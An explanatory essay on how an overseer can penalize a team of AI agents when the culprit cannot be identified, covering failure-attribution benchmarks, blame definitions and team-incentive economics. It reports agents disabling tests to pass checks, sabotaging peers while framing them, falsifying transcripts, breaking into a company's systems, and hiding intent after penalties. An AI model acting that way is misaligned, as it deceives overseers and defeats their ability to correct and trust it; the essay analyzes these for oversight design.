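# Penalizing a whole group of AI agents when the one that misbehaved cannot be identified

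## The problem and the choices open to an overseer

A group penalty gives every member of a group the same penalty because at least one of them caused a failure. For example, a teacher might keep the whole class in after one pupil has thrown something. The idea has become relevant to AI because companies now set several AI agents to work on one job. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out a task by itself in many steps. When the job goes wrong, the company may know that one of the agents was at fault but have no way to find out which. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib write in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that the first question the law will have to ask in such cases is "Which AI Did It?"

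Suppose five coding agents share a repository, the common store of a software project's files. They are instances (running copies) of one model, each with its own task and its own context, the text it is working from. One of the project's automatic tests keeps failing, so one agent marks it to be skipped. The remaining tests pass, and the faulty code goes out to users. The overseer, meaning the person, company or program that judges the agents and sets their rewards, penalties and permissions, finds the skipped test a day later. All five agents submit their changes through one account, so the logs record the edit and its time but not which agent made it.

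Coding agents do behave like this. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) lists changing the tests as one way agents pass checks without doing the work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) collects cases in which agents altered the test set-up, or the choice of tests to run, instead of fixing the fault in the software. The incentive comes from how people supervise such agents, which according to *SpecBench* (2026) now rests on the automated test suite alone. *SpecBench* let agents see one set of tests and held back another. Every model could pass all the visible tests on every task, but the gap between pass rates on the visible and hidden tests widened as the tasks grew more complex.

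*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, though it already listed the diffusion of accountability among the problems to expect. Such groups are no longer rare. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that used a shared repository and database to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin reports that Cursor, which makes software for programmers, had hundreds of agents working at once on the same branch of a single project, and that some projects ran for weeks. Small teams are an everyday product. GitHub's *How Squad runs coordinated AI agents inside your repository* describes agents that keep their design decisions in a shared file. The damage can also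 be much worse than a skipped test. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, an attack that Anderson discusses in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

A culprit can be traceable even in a large group of agents. Each of the thousand agents that Martin describes had its own isolated machine and its own branch of the repository, and a classifier checked every command before it ran, so an overseer could probably have traced most edits to their source. An overseer has much less evidence when five agents share one account. A shared file of decisions helps only when agents record what they decide, and an agent that disables a test might not record it.

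### Five options

The overseer can penalize nobody, everybody, the most likely culprit, one member at random, or all members but one. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, studied the last two schemes in teams where nobody can observe individual effort. He called penalizing one random member the "scapegoat" scheme and penalizing all but one the "massacre". In his versions, the members who escape the penalty also gain what the others lose.

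Leaving such gains aside, and assuming exactly one culprit among the five agents, the options compare as follows.

| Whom the overseer penalizes | Chance that the culprit pays | Innocent agents who pay, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Everybody | 1 | 4 |
| The likeliest culprit, correctly identified with probability *p* | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| One member at random | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| All but one, spared at random | 0.8 | 3.2 |

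The size of the penalty matters as much as the number of agents that receive it. Suppose an agent in a group of five gains one point by disabling the test and considers only the average penalty it would receive. Penalizing everybody then deters the agent if the penalty is above one point. If the overseer spares one member at random, the penalty has to exceed 1.25 points, and if the overseer penalizes only one member at random, it has to exceed five.

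For the four innocent agents the choice among these three schemes makes no difference on average. At the smallest penalty that deters, they lose four points between them each time a failure happens anyway, whether the overseer spreads the penalty or draws lots. Only evidence brings that figure down. An overseer whose suspicion is right half the time needs a penalty of two points, and the innocent agents then lose one point between them. (Agents that dislike risk are another matter, and Rasmusen's argument for the massacre depends on them.)

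Suspicion is this useful only if the culprit cannot direct it at another agent. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three instances of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the other two. The instances began sabotaging one another, and some of the malicious code they deployed was disguised as another agent's work. An overseer who penalized the most likely culprit could easily have penalized the victim.

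The choice of penalty also depends on what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, of whom Anna always gets the blame. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty. But if both twins are content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will restrain them. The same applies to the five coding agents. If each wants only its own task finished, a group penalty hits one culprit and four bystanders. If all five want the project to pass and do not mind which of them is penalized, a penalty on one leaves the other four free to carry on, and only a penalty on all five affects the culprit's aims. Instances with the same weights might share aims in this way, though nothing guarantees it.

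### Deterrence and training

A penalty can deter an agent only if the agent learns of the penalty before acting and the penalty interferes with something the agent is pursuing. Arbel and colleagues require only these two conditions and do not require the agent to be conscious.

The standard way to predict what several such agents will do is to look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, one for each agent, where no agent could do better by changing only its own. If the overseer penalizes all five coding agents whenever a disabled test turns up, and the penalty outweighs the gain from disabling tests, it is a Nash equilibrium for all five to leave the tests alone. It is also a Nash equilibrium for all five to disable tests, because an agent that stopped on its own would give up its gain and still be penalized for the tests the others disabled.

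*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how twelve language models respond to a penalty they can foresee. Each model played a company's purchasing assistant choosing among five suppliers. An environmental rule called for certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the rule every time when it was worded as a command with no mention of a fine. It obeyed 34% of the time when a small fine and an unlikely audit were added, and 100% of the time when the fine was large and likely. The small fine seems to have led the model to treat breaking the rule as an expense rather than as something forbidden. Five of the twelve models did not react to the small fine.

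News of a penalty on someone else had a stronger effect on some models. With softer wording and a small fine, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but 92% of the time after reading that another company had paid a fine. Stated consequences therefore affect these models' behavior, sometimes in the wrong direction. But every fine in the experiment fell on the agent's employer, so the results don't show whether an agent would act to spare itself, let alone its teammates.

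A penalty can also work through training, even if the agents don't anticipate it. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, to make rewarded behavior more likely. The reward is a number that the training program gives each run. In the example, it might be 1 if every active test passes, so the team with the disabled test gets the same reward as an honest team unless somebody notices. Penalizing nobody therefore reinforces disabling the test.

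Most training of this sort uses a policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when the reward that follows is above a baseline and less likely when it is below. For the five agents, the baseline could be the average reward that such a team earns on such a job. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage. If the baseline is 0.75 and the overseer cuts the team's reward to −1, the advantage is −1.75. Because it is negative, training discourages what happened in the run, and later agents become less likely to disable a test.

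One widely used policy-gradient method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, takes its baseline from several runs of the same task. For run *i* out of *G* runs, with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G, the advantage is

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*_G) / *G*

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) calculates a run's advantage by subtracting the average reward of a set of runs from that run's reward (the usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards). Suppose the five agents do the job eight times, seven times honestly for a reward of 1 and once with the test disabled for a reward of −1. The average is 0.75, so each honest run has an advantage of +0.25 and the dishonest run has an advantage of −1.75. The "group" in the method's name is the set of eight runs, not the team of five agents.

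This calculation does not depend on whether any agent expected the penalty or minded it. It can also reinforce bad behavior just as well as good behavior. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which coding agents trained with GRPO on a pass-or-fail test reward learned to pass without solving the problem, and some other agents copied the trick from their code.

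Training has its own weakness, because it rewards whatever avoids the penalty. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a comparison of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, finds nothing in its record that matches classical deterrence, which would require an agent to anticipate the sanction. It does find parallels to offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend. It cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which penalizing "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning produced models that hid their intent and kept misbehaving. Penalizing the five coding agents for every disabled test the overseer finds will favor leaving tests alone, but it will equally favor disabling them where the overseer does not look. *Deviant Machines* therefore advises keeping the signal the overseer penalizes separate from the one the overseer monitors.

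### When the agent has already finished

By the time the overseer finds the disabled test, the instance responsible may have completed its task and shut down. Arbel and colleagues tell a story set in 2030 in which a swarm of agents improves a family's internet connection by getting into a defense contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents involved no longer exist, so there is nothing to take from them. Even an agent that keeps running may not remember in one round that it was sanctioned in the last, as Johnson (2026) points out in *Deliberative Curation*. Johnson concludes from how such agents are built that sanctions on them have to be access limits that the system enforces, but the paper's simulations never apply the sanctions.

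People in teams usually have a future to protect, but agents, as Anthropic puts it, have "no reputation to lose", and no colleague will remember them. Disapproval from other agents may not deter them either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says nobody knows whether an agent would behave differently after receiving it, and that the answer may differ between an agent that directs others and a sub-agent that exists for a single task.

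An instance that expects to end with its task can still have a stake in whether its work is accepted. The overseer might announce at the start that if any agent disables a test, the whole team's work will be rejected. An agent that wants its work accepted would count that as a loss and could take it into account during the task. The overseer would have to test whether a given model cares enough about acceptance for this to work. A penalty in training, by contrast, does not affect the finished instance, only later ones, through their weights.

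Stopping the agents can look like penalizing them, but it has a different purpose. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) classes both as sanctions, which include cuts to an agent's reward or score and limits on its access to other agents. An overseer who takes away all five agents' right to change the repository until somebody has restored the test and checked the rest of the code is containing the harm. This works even on an agent that did not foresee the suspension and will not learn from it, and it does not presume that any particular agent is guilty. It is justified if the damage the unknown culprit could still do outweighs the work the other four lose in the meantime. It can also end as soon as the danger is over, whereas a penalty meant to deter has to be large enough to exceed what the culprit gained. If the agents know beforehand that disabling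 a test will get the whole group suspended, the suspension may also deter them, but the overseer has good reason to use it even if it does not.

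## First step: find out how far the failure can be traced

An overseer who can prove which agent disabled the test has no need to penalize the other four. The case for a group penalty gets stronger as the evidence gets weaker, so the overseer should first find out how good the evidence is. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the agent and the action that made a team fail. They now mostly use a language model as the judge, which reads the log of the failed run and picks the agent it judges responsible.

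### Searching the log

A failed run usually contains several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a test for the ones that matter, and later studies have mostly kept it. Take the failed run, correct one action, leave everything before it unchanged and let the later steps adjust. If the run now succeeds, that action was a "decisive error". In symbols, let *Z* be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds. If *τ* is the original run and *τ*′ is the same run with agent *i*'s action at step *t* corrected, the action is a decisive error when

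*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*′) = 0

Where a run has more than one decisive error, Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest.

The benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. An algorithm assembled every team except Magentic-One, whose five agents were designed by hand. Magentic-One's runs last up to 130 steps, while the other teams' runs never exceed 10. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled those by discussion.

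Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o search the logs in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. In the third, it kept choosing the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake until one step remained. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. On the generated teams, reading the whole log found the step less often than random guessing. A judge seems to need the whole conversation to tell which agent misled the others, but it has trouble locating single steps in a long text.

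Another approach is to train a model for the task. One such model is AgenTracer. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), its developers trained a small open model with GRPO on 2,500 failed runs in which the faulty step was marked. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMFA, a method that needs no training, and compares it with AgenTracer. AgenTracer identified the right agent about 64% of the time, and EMFA did better. EMFA starts from the wrong answer and works backward through the steps whose output fed into it. It keeps at most four suspect steps, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have saved the run. EMFA ran on GPT-4o, the same model Zhang and colleagues had used, so its gains come from the method.

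*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also maps which steps relied on which earlier ones. In one example, a web-browsing agent fetched a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in that table, and at step 19 the team answered "five" when the answer was six. The table was correct, so the blame belongs to the second agent. With the open model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the right agent in 72.3% of all 184 runs and the exact step in 52.7%.

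Newer models have closed much of the gap by themselves. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the logs. Weighted by the size of the benchmark's two parts, its accuracy in naming the agent comes to about 72%, level with DeFA's, though it found the exact step less often. (The scores on the hand-designed team are all multiples of 1/28, so they probably rest on only 28 runs.)

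| Method | Source | Hand-designed team: agent / exact step | Generated teams: agent / exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Zhang and colleagues | 12% / 4% | 29% / 19% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | Zhang and colleagues | 53% / 4% | 51% / 14% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | Zhang and colleagues | 33% / 9% | 26% / 15% |
| GPT-4o, halving the log | Zhang and colleagues | 36% / 7% | 30% / 17% |
| AgenTracer, a trained model | Liao and colleagues | 64% / 21% | 64% / 37% |
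| EMFA, on GPT-4o | Liao and colleagues | 74% / 33% | 67% / 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | Zheng and colleagues | 82% / 36% | 67% / 51% |

(The GPT-4o rows are from tests in which the judge did not have the correct answer to the team's question.)

Tracing can probably be improved. In small open models, Zheng and colleagues found that the internal activations held more information about the faulty step than the models' answers did. A simple classifier using one Qwen model's activations located the step in 48% of the generated runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%.

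### How far to trust the scores

The highest scores come from errors that researchers planted. In Who&When Pro, a successor to the first benchmark, researchers add an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step to make the agent go wrong, so they know where the fault lies. On runs from this benchmark, DeFA named the right agent 85.4% of the time and the exact step 80.3% of the time.

Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, showed that planted errors can be easy to spot for the wrong reasons. They took 311 runs of an agent that plays text games and gave a simple word-based classifier one step at a time, without the rest of the run. It found the planted error in every run, while GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8%. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels were also almost perfect, because the agent's recorded reasoning happened to stop right after the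 error. When they filled in plausible reasoning after that point, those models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

On a different benchmark with both planted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 54.5% of the natural ones. An overseer investigating a natural failure should therefore expect accuracy nearer to DeFA's 72% than to its 85%.

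Accuracy also depends on how the team works. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compares eight methods on 1,228 failed runs. The paper's own method had the best average accuracy, identifying the right agent 66.8% of the time, but its accuracy ranged from 84% on planted errors in Magentic-One to 59% on planted errors in a team whose agents debate one another. An overseer of five coding agents therefore can't assume that a method will be as accurate for them as it was on a benchmark of web searches.

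Some of the remaining errors may not be errors, because experts can disagree about which step was at fault. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently labeled 289 failed runs and disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who thought the agents should have searched the web first blamed a different step from an analyst who thought they could start by writing code. This is a reason to penalize only breaches of rules the agents had been given. Experts would probably agree more readily that an agent should not have disabled a test than that it should have searched the web first.

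The choice of score also matters when comparing attribution tools. Xu and Gao tested a rule that blames every agent in the conversation, as a group penalty does. On a lenient score that gives partial credit, the rule got 49.2% and GPT-4.1 got 50.0%. When an answer had to name the exact set of faulty agents, the rule got 1.5% and GPT-4.1 got 20.7%. An overseer who relies on the lenient score could choose a tool that appears no better than blaming everybody.

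### When no single agent is the culprit

So far the agent that disabled the test has been the only one at fault, but another agent may have caused the test to fail. Suppose that one of the five agents, the coder, wrote a bug at step 10, and another, the tester, disabled the test that caught it at step 14. Both actions are decisive errors, because users would not have received faulty code if either agent had acted correctly. Following the rule of blaming the earliest error would mean blaming the coder, who made an ordinary mistake, and letting off the tester, who hid it.

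Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to define blame in ways that avoid such results. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines an agent as blameworthy to the degree that, by its own beliefs when it acted, another action would have made the bad outcome less likely. The agent is less blameworthy if that other action would have been burdensome. If the coder believed that its code had a 2% chance of harming users and that extra care would have cut this to 1%, its blameworthiness is at most 0.01. If the tester believed that skipping the test raised the chance of harm from 5% to 90%, its blameworthiness is at most 0.85.

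*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) gives a yes-or-no definition, under which an agent or group of agents is to blame if the outcome happened and they knew how to prevent it. The tester knew how, since it only had to leave the test alone, but the coder did not know there was a bug. To apply either definition, the overseer needs evidence of what each agent knew, and some of that evidence exists for language-model agents. If the overseer has kept the text each agent was working from, it can check whether that text included the message about the failing test.

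The opposite difficulty arises when two agents each do enough to cause the failure. Suppose one agent marks the test to be skipped, while another, working separately, removes it from the list of tests to run. If only one of these actions is corrected, the test still doesn't run. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the run therefore contains no decisive error and has no culprit.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness fails here too. If each agent was sure the other would remove the test anyway, neither believed it could make a difference, so neither is blameworthy under the definition. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, therefore start with groups. The two agents together could have kept the test running, so the pair is blameworthy even though neither member is on its own. They then divide the pair's blame using the Shapley value,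 a rule from game theory. Each agent's share is the amount of blame it adds when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Each of the two agents adds nothing if it joins before the other and all the blame if it joins after, so each gets half. The other three agents in the team add nothing in any order and get none. The argument therefore supports penalizing only two of the five agents, even though neither is to blame on its own.

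Dividing blame this way causes problems when agents act many times in sequence. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several rules and concluded that none is best. Under the Shapley value, an agent that improves its behavior does not always receive less blame, which is a serious flaw in a rule meant to set penalties. A related rule, the Banzhaf index, can assign more total blame than there was harm. Their comparison concerns a team's average performance. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) deals with particular events in a single run, which is closer to the situation of an overseer who has found one disabled test.

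The fault may also lie with whoever set up the team. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,600 runs in which poor coordination and faulty system design did as much harm as mistakes by individual models. If the overseer told the tester to get every test passing by noon and gave it no way to report a bug, changing the instructions would help more than penalizing any of the agents.

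### Penalizing the best guess

Suppose one of five agents is the culprit, and a classifier identifies it correctly half the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other four. If the overseer gives a penalty *P* to whichever agent the classifier picks, the culprit's expected penalty is 0.5*P*, four times the 0.125*P* each innocent agent can expect. Under a group penalty, the culprit and the innocent agents all receive *P*.

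The group penalty does take twice as much from the culprit, but the overseer can make up the difference by doubling the penalty for the agent that the classifier names. More generally, if the culprit gains *g* by disabling the test and the classifier is right with probability *q*, the penalty must exceed *g*/*q*. At that level the innocent agents lose *g*(1 − *q*)/*q* between them each time a failure happens. For a gain of one point:

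| Whom the overseer penalizes | Smallest penalty that deters | Loss to the four innocent agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| The classifier's choice, right 20% of the time | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| The classifier's choice, right 50% of the time | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| The classifier's choice, right 72% of the time | 1.39 | 0.39 |
| The classifier's choice, right 85% of the time | 1.18 | 0.18 |

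With five agents, a classifier that is right 20% of the time does no better than picking one at random. Any more accurate classifier spares the innocent agents some of the loss, so on this measure even the weak classifiers of 2025 would have beaten a group penalty. But a less accurate classifier needs a larger penalty to deter misbehavior, as the middle column shows. If the overseer cannot impose a penalty larger than 1.5 points, perhaps because an agent can lose no more than the whole task's reward, the classifier has to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Otherwise, the overseer must either penalize more than one suspect or accept that the penalty will not deter.

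Penalizing the best guess can also deter an agent that expects a teammate to disable a test anyway. A group penalty gives that agent no reason to hold back, but under the best guess, joining in makes it more likely to be penalized. If the classifier is four times as likely to name any given culprit as any given innocent agent, joining in raises the agent's chance of being named from 12.5% to 36%. The penalty would then have to exceed 4.2 points to outweigh a gain of one, compared with 2 points for a lone culprit.

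All of this assumes that the classifier's mistakes are spread evenly across agents, and they may not be. In the hand-designed team that Zhang and colleagues studied, the web-browsing agent was most often at fault, and all three search methods also picked it most often. A judge could get much of its accuracy just by favoring that agent.

A classifier might be biased toward the tester because that agent usually handles tests. When the tester is guilty, the classifier picks it 90% of the time. When another agent is guilty, the classifier picks that agent 40% of the time, the tester 45% of the time, and each of the other three 5% of the time. If all five agents are equally likely to be the culprit, its accuracy is still 50%. But a penalty of two points no longer deters the other four agents, since each expects to lose only 0.8 points by disabling a test. To deter them, the overseer must raise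 the penalty to 2.5 points. If one of them disables a test anyway, the innocent tester loses 1.125 points on average, more than the culprit's average loss of 1 point.

In the extreme case, the classifier attributes every failure to the tester. If testers cause half of all failures, it is also right 50% of the time, and the other four agents can disable tests without being penalized. The overseer therefore needs to know the classifier's accuracy for each role and which role it names when it is wrong.

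### Records that make attribution possible

None of the methods for searching a log would help much with the five coding agents as first described. The logs in Who&When record which agent acted at every step, so a judge that finds the right step has also found the agent. The overseer of the coding agents already knows the step but can't tell which agent took it, because the agents shared an account. A better judge could only guess the agent from style or timing. Giving each agent its own account would have identified the one responsible, with almost no extra effort.

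Agent Substrate, an open-source system for running large numbers of agents, already gives each agent its own short-lived certificate, a digital document that proves which agent is making a request. Passwords and access keys stay outside the agent's machine, and a gateway adds them to requests that the overseer has approved, so an agent has no key that a teammate could steal and use in its name. Narrow permissions also make failures easier to trace. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security managers, describes giving an agent such as a code reviewer an identity that permits only its one job. If only the tester's account could change the test settings, only the tester could have disabled the test.

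A digital signature ties an action to an identity more firmly than a name in a log does. The signing program computes a code from the action and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who sent the action and whether anyone has altered it since. The program should run outside the agent's reach, since an agent that obtained a teammate's key could sign as that teammate. The log needs the same protection. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the attack on Hugging Face worked out ways to falsify their own transcripts. A common safeguard is to store the log on another machine that accepts new entries but no changes, and to include in each entry a short code computed from the previous entry, so that later edits can be detected.

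The thousand-agent team that Martin describes had much of what this requires. Each agent had its own machine and its own branch of the repository, and could reach the outside only through a gateway, which handled every request to the model, the repository or the shared database. A log kept at the gateway would show which agent sent each request, and the agents could not easily reach that log. A separate monitor reviewed all of the team's actions offline. The notes that agents left in the shared database are weaker evidence, because the agents wrote them themselves. The team needed separate machines for capacity as well, because a single shared machine ran short of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents. An overseer who adds machines for that reason also gets much of the traceability.

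Even a perfect record identifies only the agent that acted, which may not be the one at fault. Suppose the coder writes in the shared database that a test is obsolete, and the tester believes it and disables the test. The edit carries the tester's signature. Guo and colleagues' method is meant for such cases. It checks, at each point where one agent uses another's work, whether the receiving agent misused correct information or faithfully passed on a mistake. On runs of Magentic-One with planted errors, it flagged as new mistakes 70% of the handoffs it checked at the faulty step and 4% of those it checked at earlier steps.

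Sometimes the record contains no faulty step. Anderson describes an incident in which Anthropic's monitoring failed because someone had deliberately split harmful tasks into pieces and spread them across a system of agents. Each piece can look harmless on its own. An overseer with complete, signed logs would know what every agent did but could still have no agent to penalize, because the fault lies in the combination of pieces and with whoever split up the tasks.

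## When a penalty on everyone deters: the economics of teams

An overseer who cannot trace a failure to one member can still judge the team by its result. Economists call this situation moral hazard in teams, moral hazard being the problem of motivating someone whose actions nobody can observe. It leads to free-riding, because each member does all of its own work but shares the benefit with the others. A group penalty is one example of an incentive scheme in which the members' pay does not add up to what the team produced. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, argued that free-riding creates a role for an outsider to run such a scheme.

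### Why dividing the output fails

Suppose each of the five coding agents has a bug to repair. A proper repair takes 30 points of effort and adds 100 points to the value of the project, so the project is worth 500 points if all five agents make proper repairs. If they share that value equally, each agent gets only 20 of the 100 points its repair adds. That is less than the 30 points of effort, so the agent does better to disable the test that caught the bug.

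No other way of dividing the value would deter all five agents. When one repair is missing, the value falls from 500 points to 400, but nobody can tell whose repair it was. Each agent would therefore have to lose at least 30 points whenever the value drops to 400, which adds up to at least 150. But together they can lose only 100 points, because they still share the remaining 400.

If a repair cost only 15 points, the cuts would come to 75 and a suitable rule would exist. Holmstrom's result has no such exception, because agents in his model can choose any amount of effort instead of all or nothing. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the full proof. Let *x* be the team's output, *a*ᵢ the effort of agent *i*, *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) the cost of that effort and *s*ᵢ(*x*) the agent's share. Effort is efficient when the last bit of it costs exactly as much as it adds to the output:

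∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ)

An agent that cares only about its own share stops working when

*s*ᵢ′(*x*) · ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ)

Both equations hold only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1, which means that the agent gains one point for every point it adds. Every agent would need this, but it is impossible for two or more agents whose shares always add up to the output, because together they gain only one point for each point added.

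This short proof covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly. To cover rules with sudden jumps, Border supposes that output falls short of the efficient level by a small amount *ε*. Any of the *n* agents could have caused the shortfall, saving about *ε* in effort. To deter this, the rule must cut every agent's pay by about *ε*, or *nε* in total, but total pay can fall by only *ε*.

### The outsider

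The problem disappears if the agents' pay can add up to less than the output. Border describes a contract that gives each agent a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. In the example, each agent could get 40 points if the project is worth 500. An agent that skips its repair saves 30 points but loses 40, so all five doing the work is a Nash equilibrium. Economists call this a forcing contract, and an outsider who can keep the withheld output is called a budget breaker.

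The team needs an outsider to carry out the threat because it would not do so itself. The textbook chapter *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen, 2005) imagines a team that agrees to throw away its output if it produces less than 100, and then produces 99. Every member would rather break the agreement and share the 99.

An overseer who trains AI agents is an unusually good budget breaker. A reward in training is a number, so the overseer can give all five agents −1 without gaining or losing anything, and the five rewards do not have to add up to any particular total. In deployment, the overseer can lose useful work by penalizing the team. To reject the whole team's work, it has to discard four good repairs along with the disabled test, and if a deadline is close it may accept the 99 instead.

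A group penalty may also fail to deter if the person imposing it is reluctant to blame the innocent. Li and Schnedler (2024), in *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame*, model a manager who will blame only a member who caused the failure. When the whole team is responsible, she cannot tell who that was, so she blames nobody. The members foresee this and do nothing, even though they could easily have coordinated their work. Making one member responsible in advance solves the problem by giving that member a reason to get the others to help, but only if the manager cannot blame anyone else. This weakness mainly affects overseers who decide case by case, because a program can apply penalties automatically even when the culprit is unknown.

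The outsider, who collects the output whenever it falls short, may also want the team to fail. The economists Eswaran and Kotwal raised this objection to Holmstrom's solution, and Rasmusen makes the same point. A company that pays an AI provider only for accepted work, but can still use the code it rejects, has a similar reason to find fault. A penalty that is only a number in training does not create this incentive.

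### What the threat depends on

A forcing contract works because all the agents lose the bonus if any one of them slacks. According to Rasmusen's textbook chapter, free-riding returns when output varies randomly or the target is uncertain. Suppose luck can raise or lower the coding project's value by up to 200 points, with every amount equally likely. A team that does all its repairs now misses the target of 500 half the time. An agent that skips its repair lowers the chance of a bonus from 50% to 25%, so the bonus must exceed 120 points to outweigh the 30 it saves. An easier target would penalize fewer honest teams, but it would also make it easier for an agent to skip its repair unnoticed.

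A limit on penalties makes this worse. The chapter's example is an executive whose effort costs him 10 and raises the chance of a large profit from 50% to 90%. To motivate him, the company must pay him at least 25 more after a success than after a failure. If it cannot take money from him, it has to pay him nothing after a failure and 25 after a success. He comes out 12.5 ahead on average, when 5 would have been enough for him to take the job. An overseer that cannot set a reward below zero can likewise strengthen the incentive by raising the reward for good work.

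Even a large enough bonus does not guarantee effort. As with the penalty for disabled tests, there is a second equilibrium in which all five agents skip their repairs. Whether a team ends up there depends on what its members expect of one another, especially in a large group.

### The effect of group size

To one agent, its teammates' offenses are a kind of noise, and there is more of it in a larger group. Suppose misbehaving gains an agent 1 point, the overseer detects each offense half the time, and every other agent misbehaves 1% of the time. If the overseer detects anything, all *n* agents get the same penalty *P* once, however many of them offended. An agent's own offense then matters only if the overseer detects it and detects no one else's. The chance of detecting an offense by any particular teammate is 0.005, so the penalty deters the agent if

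*P* × 0.5 × 0.995ⁿ⁻¹ > 1, or *P* > 2 / 0.995ⁿ⁻¹

| Agents in the group | Chance of a penalty for an agent that behaves | Smallest penalty that deters | Average loss to an agent that behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 39.1% | 3.29 | 1.29 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 299 | 297 |

For five agents, the group penalty needs to be only slightly larger than a penalty on one agent working alone. In a group of a thousand, the size of the team that Martin describes, an agent is almost certain to be penalized even if it behaves, so it has little to lose by misbehaving. A penalty of 299 points would deter it, but every agent that behaved would lose 297 points on average to prevent an offense worth 1 point. If the overseer cannot take more than 10 points from an agent, the group penalty stops deterring misbehavior once the group has a little over 320 agents.

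The overseer can avoid much of this by keeping the groups small. If it divides a thousand agents into 200 teams of five, and its records show which team an offense came from, a penalty of 2.04 is enough again.

The penalty needed also depends heavily on how often the other agents misbehave. In a group of 100, it rises from 3.29 to about 321 if the others misbehave 10% of the time instead of 1%. In a group of five where the other four always misbehave, only a penalty above 32 deters the fifth. A penalty between roughly 2 and 32 therefore allows two outcomes in that group, one where all five behave and one where all five misbehave. A penalty of 5 could keep the group honest if it already was, but it may have no effect if the overseer introduces it after misbehavior has become normal.

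### Charging for every offense

The large group's problem arises because the overseer penalizes it only once. If the overseer instead deducts just over 2 points from every agent for each offense it detects, an agent loses more than 1 point on average for its own offense, whatever the others do. That removes the equilibrium in which everyone misbehaves, and the penalty per offense does not have to grow with the group. Agents that behave still lose points for others' offenses, but in a group of a thousand their average loss is about 10 points instead of 297.

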